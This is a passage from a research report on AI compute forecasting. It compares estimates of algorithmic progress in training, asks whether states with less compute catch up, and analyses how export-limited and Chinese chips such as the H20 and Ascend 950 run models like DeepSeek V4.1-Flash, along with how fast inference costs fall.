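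These studies mostly reflect pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They capture less of the progress in post-training, which later teaches the model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Ho's best guess for all training is a gain of about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that in 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed a gain of about 4 times a year. His guess deserves some weight even without published data behind it, because he can see Anthropic's internal results.

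### Retraining old designs

Experiments can separate causes that past data mix together. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by training small models with old and new methods.

They began with ablations, experiments that change one component of a model and measure how much more or less compute it then needs. They tested five components of a Transformer, the design behind modern language models, including the optimizer, which adjusts the model's stored values during training. Most of the changes cut the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. Combined with the switch to the Transformer from an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, the changes cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so combining results from individual papers can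 exaggerate progress. Even with published estimates for improvements they did not test, such as better data, the total came to about 76.

To explain the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes. They measured each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text, and subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach. The remaining excess loss fell with compute C as follows:

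LSTM: excess loss ∝ C^(−0.067)

Transformer: excess loss ∝ C^(−0.093)

The Transformer improves faster as compute grows, so its advantage is greater in larger training runs. In the experiments, the gain rose from 7.9 at a fairly high loss to 29 at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute that notable models typically used in 2017 and estimated a gain of about 77.

A change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data also became more valuable with scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that developers should increase size and data equally. At the scale of 2023 models, the reconstruction is:

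352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (Kaplan to Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of this total, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. Tadepalli calculates that the part that does not depend on scale is only about 9% a year.

The reconstruction extrapolates far beyond the scale of its experiments. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, or stored values, and the LSTMs had at most 20.5 million, while DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, while the 2023 models in the reconstruction used about 10²², roughly 100,000 times as many. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% can move the total gain as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold, even if the curves still fit the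 measurements at 10¹⁶ operations. Over eleven years, those totals correspond to yearly gains of 1.8-fold and 2.6-fold, so the annual rate is less sensitive to the exponents than the total is. The two scale-dependent changes also account for most of the gain in every variant that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

Better data may explain much of what is missing. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published model recipes and public collections of training text, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave only about a 15-fold gain, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han warn that their runs, of at most 10¹⁹ operations, were too small to show the full benefit of many recipes. They also left out synthetic data, which AI models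 generate, and data that companies buy from human experts.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, likewise attributes most of the measured gain to data, though he sees signs that new designs and training methods have recently begun to contribute more. Data also helps explain why, as Ho points out, models improved in the year before Ho wrote despite little growth in training compute. Progress should have slowed if it came only from scale-dependent methods.

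The estimates compare as follows:

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range | Gain after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small retrained models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 | 4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstruction, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 | 9 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Past language models, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 27 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 | about 200 |
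| Anson Ho's best guess | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1,000 |

The ranges measure different things. For example, Patel and Han's range covers one standard deviation of experimental error, while Gundlach and colleagues' shows only the effect of changing the exponents. The lower estimates also leave out more kinds of progress. An algorithmic gain of 2 to 10 times a year seems reasonable for projecting what a state can train, and the case for the upper half of that range depends mainly on post-training.

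### What a state with less compute gains

If a method's benefit grows with scale, a state with more compute gains more from it than a rival that adopts the same published method. Suppose one state trains its best model with a tenth of the other's compute. On the fitted curves, its excess loss would be 17% higher than its rival's if both used LSTMs (10^0.067 = 1.17) and 24% higher if both used Transformers (10^0.093 = 1.24). Switching to Transformers would therefore improve both states' models but widen the proportional gap between them. An LSTM needs more compute than a Transformer to reach the same loss, and the ratio between the two grows about 2.4 times with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

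A forecaster who assumes threefold yearly efficiency gains for a state whose training runs are not growing may therefore count other countries' compute growth as that state's algorithmic progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using an earlier version of the reconstruction, estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months from 2017 to 2025 when training runs grew as they did historically. If every run had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, and most of that gain would still have come from the switch to the Transformer.

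The rate also depends on the older method used for comparison. A Transformer can be made more efficient by building it as a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each word. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the efficiency gain from successively larger models of this kind grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, an older design, but stays at a factor of 2 relative to ordinary Transformers of the same size. A state that already uses Transformers cannot get the gain from switching to them again.

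For China, the correction is probably modest. It depends on the size of individual training runs, and a state with a small total stock can still concentrate many chips on one run. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, notes that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million H100-hours to train, about eleven times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek's V3. That difference is much smaller than the one between either run and the laboratory experiments. Josephson also finds that the methods that helped DeepSeek most, including a mixture of experts, work best at large scale. China has enough compute to benefit from such methods, though perhaps not as much as the United States does.

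Some improvements may favour the state with less compute. Small models have little spare capacity, so they gain a lot from carefully selected data, while Patel and Han suggest that large models may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study which found that filtering data stops helping once a developer has enough compute. It is less clear whether post-training improvements favour small or large scale, but Forethought thinks they probably favour large scale, because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successful attempts, works poorly if the model rarely succeeds.

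Less compute can also make new methods harder to discover. Multi-query attention, a technique that saves memory, seemed to offer little when researchers tested it on small models in 2019, but it became important in larger ones. Josephson therefore expects export controls to slow the discovery of major new methods. The AI researcher Tom Davidson objects that researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few laboratories can do the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. But a country with more than a million H100e can run many such experiments, which weakens the case for a large effect on China. China's disadvantage is more likely to be that it can run fewer of them at once.

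### Do weaker states catch up?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that large investors in compute can keep their lead even as everyone's methods improve. In its model, performance rises with spending on compute. Better hardware and algorithms lower the cost of a given performance (the access effect) and raise the performance a given budget buys (the performance effect). A large investor reaches a new capability first. Medium-sized investors reach it later, and individuals later still, but by then the large investor has reached a better one.

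Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their formula for loss is:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Since loss cannot fall below 1.7, each further doubling of compute reduces it by less. The paper compares a developer who always spends $1,000 with one whose spending starts at $1,000 and grows by a factor of 3.57 a year. For both, hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by a factor of 2.8. The gap in loss between them widens at first, peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks towards zero, although the richer developer's lead in compute keeps growing.

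The two arguments can be compared using the imaginary states A and B from the start of the report. A begins with a tenth of B's compute, and its usable capacity grows 6 times a year against B's 7.5. The table assumes that both devote the same share of it to their largest training run. It measures the gap between their models first with the loss formula, and then with the capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, on which the frontier rises 0.55 points a year:

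| | Start | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's usable capacity as a multiple of A's | 10 | 15.6 | 30.5 |
| Difference in loss (start = 100) | 100 | 66 | 34 |
| Difference in capability, in months of frontier progress | 8 | 10 | 13 |

A is catching up in predicting text while falling further behind on benchmarks. Loss can't fall below a certain level, but the capability scale has no upper limit because researchers keep adding harder tests. On that scale, a given ratio of compute always produces the same difference in capability. The convergence argument therefore depends on whether small differences in loss still matter.

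Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson give reasons to think that they do. If a task takes several steps and an error at any step ruins the result, the stronger model keeps its advantage for longer. In direct competition, a slight edge can decide who wins, as Pilz and colleagues also point out. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data can take models beyond imitating human text, where the loss formula may no longer apply. This last objection has become more important because many of the gains of the past two years have come from reinforcement learning.

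The historical evidence is too limited to settle the matter. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compared the best models of a given size with the best models overall, using size as a rough proxy for training compute, and the gap appeared constant or growing. Gundlach's later experiments also weaken the convergence argument, because they imply that the $1,000 developer would probably gain less than 2.8 times a year from better algorithms. In the example above, if A's algorithms improved only twofold a year while B's still improved threefold, the difference in loss would shrink by 8% over two years instead of 34%.

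There is little disagreement about particular tasks. Pilz and colleagues accept that smaller investors catch up on tasks where performance has a practical ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits. A weaker state will eventually be able to train a model that does any fixed task well enough, including a dangerous task. But the stronger state can keep an advantage in open-ended contests, such as finding and defending against software flaws.

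### How methods spread between countries

Both arguments begin by assuming that everyone gets new methods at the same time. That was closer to the truth in 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2's design, data and algorithms. It published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect unpublished methods to spread mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change companies. Josephson lists DeepSeek among the developers whose implementation details are public. American companies can therefore combine DeepSeek's methods with their own secret ones, while Chinese companies have to rediscover American companies' secret methods or get them some other way.

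A forecaster can represent secrecy as a delay. If methods improve by a factor g each year and reach the weaker state d years late, then:

weaker state's efficiency ÷ leader's efficiency = g^(−d)

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a six-month delay leaves the weaker state's methods 1.7 times less efficient, and a one-year delay leaves them 3 times less efficient. If it grows tenfold each year, a six-month delay leaves them 3.2 times less efficient. The gap stays the same if the delay is constant, and would grow only if the delay lengthened or some methods never arrived.

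Delays may be short for the most valuable methods. Forethought argues that scale-dependent methods become easier to find as training runs grow, because even a clumsy version then clearly beats the old approach. A weaker state might therefore rediscover a secret method once its own runs reach the scale at which the leader found it. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models, within months and with less training compute. Epoch AI considers this plausible if methods improve several times a year, especially if DeepSeek also trained on other models' outputs.

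Data may spread less easily than algorithms. Anyone can use the public collections that Patel and Han tested, but leading American companies also spend billions of dollars on data, including expert-written examples and simulated tasks for reinforcement learning. A rival can learn the general approach from a paper or a former employee, but it still has to pay for similar data or find a substitute.

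## How can older or weaker chips run newer AI models?

How fast a chip runs a finished model often depends more on its memory than on its arithmetic. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, note that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. An old chip is therefore often less outdated at running models than its H100e value suggests.

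### Prefill and decode

In prefill, the first of inference's two stages, the model processes all the prompt's tokens at once, so the chip can use each parameter it fetches from memory for many tokens. The arithmetic takes longer than the fetching, so arithmetic speed is the main limit.

In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. With a single user, the chip has to fetch the parameters again for every token and does very little arithmetic with each parameter, so memory bandwidth is the main limit.

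The stored context, which engineers call the KV cache, links the two stages. It holds intermediate results for every token so far, which saves the model from rereading the whole text to write each new token. It grows with the length of the prompt and the answer.

Each parameter that a model uses takes one multiplication and one addition per token. Leaving out the work of comparing tokens with one another, this gives a minimum time for prefill:

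prefill time ≥ 2 × parameters used per token × prompt tokens ÷ arithmetic speed

In decode, a chip cannot write a token before it has read the parameters that the token needs, so:

tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

### One model on two chips

DeepSeek released its open-weight model V4.1-Flash in September 2026. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion of them for each token of the prompt and 16 billion for each token of the answer.

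Nvidia's H20, the export-limited chip in this comparison, has 96 GB of memory, 4 terabytes a second of bandwidth and an 8-bit speed of about 0.3 petaFLOPS. It has 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but 83% of its bandwidth. Nvidia's B300, the current chip, has 288 GB of memory, 8 terabytes a second of bandwidth and a speed of about 5 petaFLOPS. The H20 has 6% of the B300's arithmetic speed and half its bandwidth.

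A model has to fit in memory before the chips' speed matters. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, lists the model's files at 511 GB and recommends at least 614 GB of memory. One H20 has far too little memory, but a server with eight has 768 GB. Two B300s are enough if the operator moves 197 GB of lookup tables to the server's ordinary memory.

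The bytes read per token follow from vLLM's breakdown of the files. The model is a mixture of experts. For each token it picks 6 of the 384 blocks of parameters, called experts, in each layer. The chosen experts hold about 8.5 billion parameters in total, stored in 4 bits (half a byte) each. Another 7.4 billion parameters, which every token uses, take up one byte each. Scaling factors for these low-precision numbers add about 0.5 GB:

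(8.5 billion × 0.5) + (7.4 billion × 1) + 0.5 billion ≈ 12.1 GB per token

Eight H20s: 32,000 GB a second ÷ 12.1 GB ≈ 2,600 tokens a second

Eight B300s: 64,000 GB a second ÷ 12.1 GB ≈ 5,300 tokens a second

The B300s are only twice as fast as the H20s on this measure, but they are about 17 times as fast in prefill. Reading a 98,000-token prompt would take the H20s at least 0.66 seconds and the B300s 0.04 seconds.

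Real systems run far below the decode ceiling for a single user. *NVIDIA H20 (8x)* (2025), a benchmark published by the AI service haimaker.ai, measured 38 tokens a second on eight H20s running DeepSeek-V3.1, an older model that uses 37 billion parameters per token. At one byte per parameter, the ceiling would be about 860 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* explain that at very high speeds the limit is latency, not bandwidth. The chip has to start and finish many small programs for every token, and the time memory takes to begin responding has hardly improved between generations. So for one user, a new chip's advantage may be even smaller than its bandwidth suggests.

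### Serving many users at once

A chip can advance many users' answers together. In each step it reads the parameters once and uses them to write one token for everybody, which spreads the cost of reading memory but adds arithmetic for each user. The minimum time for a step is whichever of these is longer:

bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth

users × 2 × parameters used per token ÷ arithmetic speed

With a mixture of experts, the bytes read also rise at first, because different users' tokens use different experts. The table assumes that tokens are assigned to experts at random and leaves out the stored context and communication between chips, so its figures are upper limits rather than predictions.

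| Users | Data read per step | Eight H20s, tokens/s per user | Eight H20s, total tokens/s | Eight B300s, tokens/s per user | Eight B300s, total tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 GB | 2,600 | 2,600 | 5,300 | 5,300 |
| 8 | 42 GB | 770 | 6,100 | 1,500 | 12,000 |
| 64 | 191 GB | 170 | 11,000 | 340 | 21,000 |
| 256 | 291 GB | 110 | 28,000 | 220 | 56,000 |
| 1,024 | 296 GB | 73 | 74,000 | 220 | 220,000 |
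| 4,096 | 296 GB | 18 | 74,000 | 220 | 890,000 |

The B300s stay twice as fast as the H20s until about 690 users, when the H20s reach the limit of their arithmetic capacity. Beyond that point, adding users to the H20s only slows everyone down, while the B300s can keep adding them. By 4,096 users, the B300s are 12 times as fast.

The haimaker.ai benchmark showed the same trade-off at a smaller scale. Going from one user to 64 raised the H20 server's total output from 38 to 865 tokens a second, but each user's speed fell to about 14 tokens a second. Energy use fell from 5.2 to 0.7 kilowatt-hours per million tokens.

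In measurements reported by 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, Huawei's Ascend 950DT was 7% behind an unnamed rival chip with 8 users and 64% behind with 256. A laboratory or ministry with a few demanding users could therefore get nearly the speed of current chips from weaker ones, but a company serving millions of people would need many more of them.

### Software changes and the limits they relieve

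A mixture-of-experts model needs less memory bandwidth and arithmetic because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. If V4.1-Flash used all of them, eight H20s would have to read 296 GB for each token, and their ceiling for one user would fall from 2,600 tokens a second to about 110. The design doesn't reduce the memory capacity needed, since the system still has to store every expert. It also adds communication between the chips that hold the experts, and the table shows that the bandwidth saving disappears once there are enough users to need every expert.

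Lower numerical precision reduces the memory capacity and bandwidth a model needs on almost any chip, but it speeds up arithmetic only on chips built to calculate in the smaller format. Storing V4.1-Flash's experts in 8 bits instead of 4 would add about 280 GB, so the model would no longer fit on eight H20s.

Huawei's older chips depend on the same saving. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* gives instructions for running that model, a 2026 release with 284 billion parameters, in 8-bit form on a server with eight 64 GB Ascend chips. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W4A8)*, from the software company Alauda, documents a test with 4-bit parameters on eight Ascend 910B4s, which have only 32 GB each and could not have held the 8-bit version.

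Shrinking the stored context reduces the memory needed and eases some of the demand on bandwidth. V4.1-Flash shares stored results between layers of the model and keeps most of them in 4 bits, which cuts the main part to 890 bytes per token. DeepSeek's first model needed 437 times as much, or about 390,000 bytes. A conversation of 98,000 tokens therefore takes 88 MB instead of 38 GB. After loading V4.1-Flash, eight H20s have about 257 GB to spare, enough in principle for some 2,900 such conversations at the new size but only six at the old one. In practice, software takes more space. vLLM fits about 20 million tokens into 38.5 GiB on each H200, or roughly 2,000 bytes per token.

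A service can also keep the stored context after answering and reuse it when a later request contains the same text. This reduces prefill work, because the model has to process only the new part of the prompt.

Drafting several tokens at once uses less bandwidth per token but more arithmetic. A small add-on model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one step, as it would read a short prompt, keeping only those before the first wrong one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a version carried over from V3, while V4.1-Flash has a new one that drafts five tokens at a time. vLLM's benchmark settings assume an average of 3.51 tokens per step with the new version.

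On the H20, drafting helps until the server reaches its arithmetic limit. Checking five guesses and writing one more token takes about six times as much arithmetic per user, so the server reaches that limit at about 115 users instead of 690. With 115 users, each can get at most about 380 tokens a second, compared with 130 without drafting. But total output stops at 43,000 tokens a second, well below the 74,000 possible without drafting. An operator with weak chips would want to draft when few people are using the service and draft less, or stop, when it is busy.

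A smaller model eases all the limits at once, if it is good enough. One way to improve it is distillation, in which the smaller model (the student) learns from a larger one (the teacher). The student is trained on the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token, which contain more information than a single correct answer. In on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash, the student generates its own attempts and learns from the teacher's probabilities at each token.

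Better design and training data can have the same effect. Before this final training, V4.1-Flash already roughly matched the basic version of the larger V4-Pro at knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a third of the parameters. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which wouldn't fit in the memory of an eight-H20 server even at 4 bits each. Operators can also run a better model on the same chips by installing new files. In October DeepSeek replaced V4.1-Flash's parameters with an improved set of the same size, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a difficult test of AI agents, rose from 31.2 to 42.3.

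### Different chips for prefill and decode

An operator can run prefill on chips with fast arithmetic, then send the stored context to chips with fast memory for decode. Separating the two stages also keeps one user's long prompt from interrupting another user's answer. An engineering write-up, besthub.dev's *How DeepSeek Achieved 15,800+ Tokens/s*, reports that splitting the stages across sixteen H20s raised throughput by 30% to 40% when each user was receiving 20 to 25 tokens a second.

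Huawei's two versions of the Ascend 950 suit this arrangement. Both perform about 1 petaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, so the cheaper 950PR should be nearly as good as the 950DT for prefill. Its maximum decode speed is only 40% of the 950DT's because its memory is slower.

Huawei's 950PR and Nvidia's H20 also complement each other. The 950PR does arithmetic about 3.4 times as fast as the H20 but has only 40% of its memory bandwidth. A Chinese company that owns both could in principle use the 950PR to process prompts and the H20 to generate answers, though it would need software to pass the stored context between two very different systems.

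Smaller stored contexts make such transfers practical. Epoch AI puts the link speed between Nvidia's racks at 100 GB a second per chip. At that speed, a stored context of 88 MB takes about a millisecond to send, while the 38 GB that DeepSeek's first model would have needed for each long conversation takes almost 0.4 seconds.

Rated speeds may not apply to every chip sold under these names. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) tested a 950PR and found that Huawei sorts its logic dies and memory by quality and sells several variants, pairing weaker memory with weaker logic. They describe the 950PR's memory as HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to phone memory.

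### CloudMatrix

Before the Ascend 950, Huawei compensated for weak chips by joining more of them together. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, calculated that it has almost twice the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system, 2.1 times the memory bandwidth and more than 3.6 times the memory.

A large system of chips suits a mixture-of-experts model, because each chip can hold a small part of the model. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how Huawei ran DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 256 experts per layer, across 320 logic dies, typically with one expert on each. For every token and layer, the software picks eight experts, sends them the token's data and collects their results. Huawei cut each outgoing message from 14 to 7.5 KB by converting the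 data to 8-bit integers. It also sent one group of users' data while the dies processed another group's, which hid some of the delay.

*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reports the throughput for a similar set-up. Each die served 60 users and produced a token for each of them every 50 milliseconds. With two dies per chip:

2 × 60 × (1,000 ÷ 50) = 2,400 tokens a second per chip

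The 144 chips in the test produced 345,000 tokens a second in total, but each user received only 20 a second. Passing data to and from the experts took up 36% of the time. The test was also easier than running a real service would be, because the texts were only about 3,000 tokens long and the system finished all the prefill before it started decoding.

DeepSeek's own early tests of the 910C were less favorable. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference* reports that the chip reached 60% of the H100's inference performance, although it has 77% of the H100's arithmetic speed and nearly the same bandwidth. DeepSeek thought hand-tuned software could raise the 60% figure.

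### DeepSeek's live traffic on the Ascend 950DT

DeepSeek (2026) provided better evidence in December 2026, when it published the software it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on the 950DT and said the chips were already handling a large amount of user traffic. Requests averaged 98,000 tokens. Half of them received the first token of an answer within 277 milliseconds, and the rest of the answer followed at 138 tokens a second. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) adds that the figures cover two hours of operation.

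The speed of the first token depends heavily on reused context. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives prefill rates per chip of 929,600 tokens a second including reused text and 26,030 without it. DeepSeek's service reused 97.2% of its input, so about 2,800 tokens of a typical request were new.

Even the lower rate corresponds to about 0.42 petaFLOPS, or 42% of the 950DT's rated 8-bit speed, before counting the work of comparing tokens with one another. It is also higher than the 22,476 tokens a second per chip that vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* reports from tests of the much stronger B300 running DeepSeek-R1 with 2,000-token prompts. The B300 was doing about four times as much arithmetic per second, because R1 uses 37 billion parameters per prompt token and V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion. A weak chip with a better-designed model can therefore process text faster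 than a current chip running a model from early 2025.

DeepSeek also compared the 950DT with an unnamed rival chip. At 80% load, each 950DT earned 117.9 yuan an hour and each rival chip 318.1, according to 赵 (2026) in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*. 赵 suspects the rival is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because DeepSeek's software supports those chips. If DeepSeek applied the same prices to both, the 950DT did 37% as much work.

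A brief financial news item, 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), breaks the comparison down by stage:

| The 950DT as a share of the rival | |
|---|---|
| Rated arithmetic speed | 18% |
| Memory bandwidth, if the rival is a B200 | 50% |
| Prefill throughput | 33% |
| Decode throughput | 42% |
| Speed for one user at low load | 94% |

The decode result falls between the two hardware ratios, as expected when many users share a chip and both limits matter. The prefill result is more surprising because arithmetic should be the main limit there. The gap is probably due to DeepSeek using a larger share of the Ascend's rated speed than of the B200's. Its software for attention, the part of the model that compares tokens, uses 98.5% of the Ascend's available arithmetic in prefill and reaches 425 trillion operations a second. On the B200 it reaches 1,350 trillion, which would be about 55%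 of the chip's rated speed if these are 16-bit operations. That leaves more room for improvement on Nvidia's chip, so better software could widen the gap again.

These results complicate the use of H100e for inference. Epoch AI expected Huawei's immature software to keep its chips from performing as well as their H100e value implies. Yet on DeepSeek's service, the 950DT did about twice as much work relative to the rival chip as its rated arithmetic speed would predict. The figures come from DeepSeek, which has an interest in showing that Chinese chips work and tuned its model for the 950DT. But it also published its code and an unfavourable revenue comparison, which makes the result more credible than a typical vendor benchmark. It would be risky to assume the same performance for other models, or for the 950PR, which the figures do not cover.

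### Where weaker chips fall short

Software support for anything other than recent Nvidia chips tends to arrive late and with faults. Alauda had to turn off one feature in its test on the 910B4 because a bug crashed long runs. On Nvidia's chips, vLLM adjusts how many drafted tokens it checks, but it cannot yet do this on AMD's. Software can make an enormous difference to performance. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a 100-fold improvement on V4 within 26 days. Gains that large partly reflect how badly new models run at first, but they also mean that an early test of a chip can be a poor guide to its performance a month later.

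The loss of speed is more permanent when a chip's hardware doesn't support a model's number format. Some older AMD chips have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so vLLM uses special software to run V4.1-Flash's 4-bit experts on them. The H20 also lacks these circuits. The B300 has them, and its rated speed rises from about 5 petaFLOPS at 8 bits to 13.5 at 4 bits.

Joining many chips is only a partial remedy. Ma and Patterson point out that decode sends frequent, small messages, so each message's delay matters more than the link's capacity. Huawei plans to connect 8,192 chips in its next system. According to Epoch AI, Huawei cannot give that many chips full-speed links to one another, so distant chips will have to use shared and possibly congested connections. Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this matters.

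Power per token is also higher. According to Patel and colleagues, the CloudMatrix uses 4.1 times as much electricity as the GB200 system, and 1.9 times as much per unit of memory bandwidth. China has power to spare, so this mainly affects cost.

Long agent tasks strain all of these limits. An agent may take a hundred steps to finish a job, and at each step it sends the model the whole history of the task plus the result of its latest action. Eight H20s working at full arithmetic speed would take over a minute to read a history of 98,000 tokens, but about two seconds if they reused earlier processing for 97% of it. Older systems don't always reuse this processing, and in Alauda's test on the 910B4, the software reused nothing. Alauda's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)* describes a later set-up that adds a shared store for old context on sixteen 64 GB 910B3s. It handled up to 32 simultaneous users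 with prompts of about 17,500 tokens without errors.

### Newer chips gain too

Most of these changes also help the newest chips, sometimes more than the old ones. Nvidia says that V4's design cuts the arithmetic per token by 73% and the stored context by 90% compared with V3.2, and those savings apply wherever the model runs. It also claims that its GB200 system delivers 30 times as much V4-Pro output per watt as the H200 when each user receives tokens at a similar speed. This vendor figure presumably reflects a favourable case. Still, the GB200 system combines 4-bit arithmetic with fast links between 72 chips, so its advantage should be greatest on large models that have to answer quickly.

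As with better training methods, savings that both states share equally leave the ratio between them unchanged. The weaker side benefits more only when a change removes an obstacle that the stronger side never faced. For example, storing V4.1-Flash's experts in 4 bits lets an eight-H20 server run a model that would otherwise not fit. An eight-B300 server has 2,304 GB of memory, so it could have run the larger version anyway.

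## How quickly does inference get cheaper, and what can a fixed fleet then do?

Better models and software let the same chips do more work each year. Companies rarely publish how much computation an answer takes, so researchers estimate the gains mainly from prices. The best current estimate is that a fixed fleet can do about three times as much work of a given difficulty each year as it could the year before. The newest leading models, however, have become more expensive to run.

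### Prices at a fixed level of performance

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, worked out what it would have cost to put each model through a whole benchmark on different dates. They took token prices from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and chips, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. The benchmarks are GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

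log(cost of the benchmark) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The logit, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. Because the equation includes the score, c measures how fast the cost changes for models that perform equally well. The main analysis leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost.

| Yearly fall in cost (90% interval) | Science | Mathematics | Software |
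|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 3.8 times (2.1 to 6.8) | 7.0 times (3.7 to 13.2) | 1.6 times (0.4 to 6.9) |
| Best-value models | 5.3 times (2.4 to 11.5) | 11.7 times (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 times (0.7 to 32) |
| Best-value open-weight models | 4.6 times (2.2 to 9.6) | 4.7 times (1.9 to 11.3) | Too few models |
| The same, without hardware gains | 3.2 times (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3 times (1.4 to 7.9) | Too few models |

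Gundlach and colleagues summarize the results for best-value models as inference prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The estimate of the fall due to software is based on only 13 data points and is consistent with no fall at all.

Prices can fall because algorithms improve, because hardware gets cheaper or because sellers accept smaller profits. Open-weight models help to remove the effect of profits, since any company can serve them and competition should keep their prices close to cost. For hardware, the paper assumes that the same performance costs 30% less each year, a factor of 1.43. The fall for science questions then splits as follows:

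3.2 (algorithms) × 1.43 (hardware) × 1.15 (competition) ≈ 5.3

The hardware study the paper cites describes the trend as a 30% rise in performance per dollar, a factor of only 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the algorithmic gain to about 3.5. With either figure, a state that buys no new chips benefits only from the algorithmic gain, so a forecaster who applied the full factor of 5 to 10 to a fixed fleet would greatly overestimate what the fleet can do.

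Even threefold a year may be too high. Newer chips have improved more at inference than in arithmetic speed. Li's figures imply that the world's capacity for agent work grew about 1.8 times as much as its 8-bit compute in a year. If something similar happened in 2024 and 2025, the regression would have counted some hardware progress as better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an experiment that held hardware constant and found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025, or about 1.8-fold a year.

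The rate also depends on how capable the model is. The cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for models with the highest science scores and by a factor of 1.7 for those with the lowest. These figures include the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. Developers may use distillation and mixture-of-experts designs more in capable models, which would explain part of the difference. A fixed fleet should therefore gain most on tasks that AI has recently become able to do, and much less on simple ones.

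### Why other estimates differ

An earlier Epoch AI study, covering April 2023 to March 2025, found that prices at a fixed level of performance fell by between about 10 and 1,000 times a year. It measured the price per token, whereas Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running the whole benchmark. The difference matters for reasoning models, which use many tokens to work through a problem before they answer. If the price per token falls tenfold but the new model uses five times as many tokens, the total cost falls only by half. The earlier study also included the first years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and had far fewer models per benchmark.

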